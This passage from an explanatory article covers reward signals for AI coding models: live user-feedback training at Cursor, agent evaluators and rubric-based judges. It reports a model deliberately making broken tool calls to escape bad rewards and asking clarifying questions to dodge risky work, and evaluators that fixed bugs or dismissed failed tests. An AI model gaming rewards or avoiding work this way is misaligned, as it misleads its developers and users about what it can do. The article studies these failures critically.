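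These are large gains, but nobody asked the engineers whether they preferred the new model. Outsiders can't examine Aone-bench, and the team reports each method's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the scores. The team also found that the new model communicated better and wasted less effort on tasks it failed, but they used another language model to judge this.

About 57 percent of the complaints concerned errors in carrying out the work, 21 percent misunderstandings, and 6 percent changes that nobody had asked for. Tests may miss the last two entirely, so users' complaints can add to what tests measure. But the categories don't include code that will be hard to maintain, and half of the conversations ended within three rounds, which left users little chance to complain about a design that would cause trouble a year later.

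### Training on live responses

Cursor shortens the cycle further by training on its customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company deploys a model, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions, all in about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

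These results come from real people, but the results are not an independent standard because Cursor trains the model on much the same reactions. An edit can also stay in a codebase because nobody has looked at it closely. Cursor typically gets its feedback within an hour, so the feedback has the same short horizon as the Qwen Team's sessions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch, since users who need a task done will notice when it isn't. Their examples only partly support this. Cursor originally discarded rollouts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A clarifying question looks helpful, so a single user would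 have trouble telling that the model was avoiding work. Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code.

How large a gain looks depends on the measure, as an earlier result from Cursor shows. After similar training, its autocomplete model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of opportunities was the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions, which is useful, but the experiment with the two CodeLlama models showed that acceptance is an unreliable guide to time saved.

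### Sending an agent to inspect a whole project

When a model writes an entire program from a description, testing it fully may take hundreds of tests, and different designs fail in different places. The Qwen Team therefore had an agent turn the description into a checklist, write and run its own tests, and give the program an overall score.

Early versions of this evaluator read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a program that couldn't start. Some repaired the bugs before marking the work, and others dismissed failed tests as unimportant. The team revised the instructions to prevent these mistakes, and the share of tasks on which the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9 to 67.4 percent. A further version with more detailed rules lowered that share to 59.6 percent.

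"Best" here means best according to the original project's tests. That is a reasonable check on whether the evaluator can recognise working software, but it can't show whether the evaluator judges anything that those tests miss.

The team then used the evaluator to choose examples for training a smaller model, which scored 11.4 before training.

| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
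| Random sample | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Chosen by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All available examples | 19,050 | 24.8 |

Training on the examples the evaluator chose scored 1.9 points higher than training on a random sample of the same size. Training on all the examples scored higher still but took longer. The 1.9-point advantage is also small compared with ordinary fluctuations between checkpoints, since the model trained on all the examples scored 23.1, 21.2 and 24.8 at successive checkpoints. The same model wrote and judged the example projects, so any type of mistake it can't detect would have stayed in the training data.

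### What a human standard would cost

Having experts write the criteria would avoid some of these problems. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including the time to design it. At that rate, the 512 tasks in one of the SWE-Gym training sets would take over 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. Serious training runs use many more tasks.

Experts also disagree. METR's reviewers accepted only 68 percent of the patches their own projects had merged, so a reward based on one reviewer's verdict would reject a lot of good work. The Qwen Team found that human raters agreed more often when they had a rubric, partly because they were less inclined to favour pages that looked impressive but didn't work.

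It would be cheaper to use experts to check the judge. A developer could have maintainers review a few hundred patches from each new version of a model and compare their verdicts with the judge's. If the judge's scores kept rising while the maintainers' approval stayed flat, the model would probably be learning to score well with the judge without writing better patches. Plesner and colleagues could detect a similar problem with their smallest judge only because they had reliable tests to compare it with. For readability, the comparison would have to be with the maintainers' verdicts.

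### Better prompts and review instead of training

A company that wants cleaner code could also change how people use the model without changing the model itself. Some evidence favours this approach. Zhu and colleagues reduced unnecessary changes just by asking models to avoid them, and stating the reviewer's requirement reduced violations in SWE-Gate.

A judge can also help without further training. Han and colleagues reused theirs to choose between possible actions while the trained 30-billion-parameter model was working. This raised the pass rate from 63.5 to 71.2 percent, a gain about three times as large as the one from putting the rubric into the reward, but the average time per issue rose from 22 to 37 minutes. The smaller model gained only 1.8 points. Yao, Zeng and colleagues used a judge to guide the search among eight candidates, and the pass rate for Qwen 3.6 27B was 71.4 percent,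 compared with 64.5 percent for a random choice. Both studies measured passing tests, but a company could use the same method with a rubric for readability.

Prompting has limits, since a third of the repairs in SWE-Gate violated a requirement that the model had just read. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the agent's instructions suggested a workflow that probably included writing a script to reproduce the bug, but before training the agent wrote one in only 3 percent of attempts. Training on rollouts chosen with the rubric raised this to at most 9.8 percent.

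Extra prompts, judging and rounds of review also add time to every task, whereas a developer trains the model once and all its users benefit. Training suits habits that nearly all maintainers want, such as keeping a patch within its task. Conventions that differ between projects are easier to put in a prompt, where a maintainer can change them the same day.
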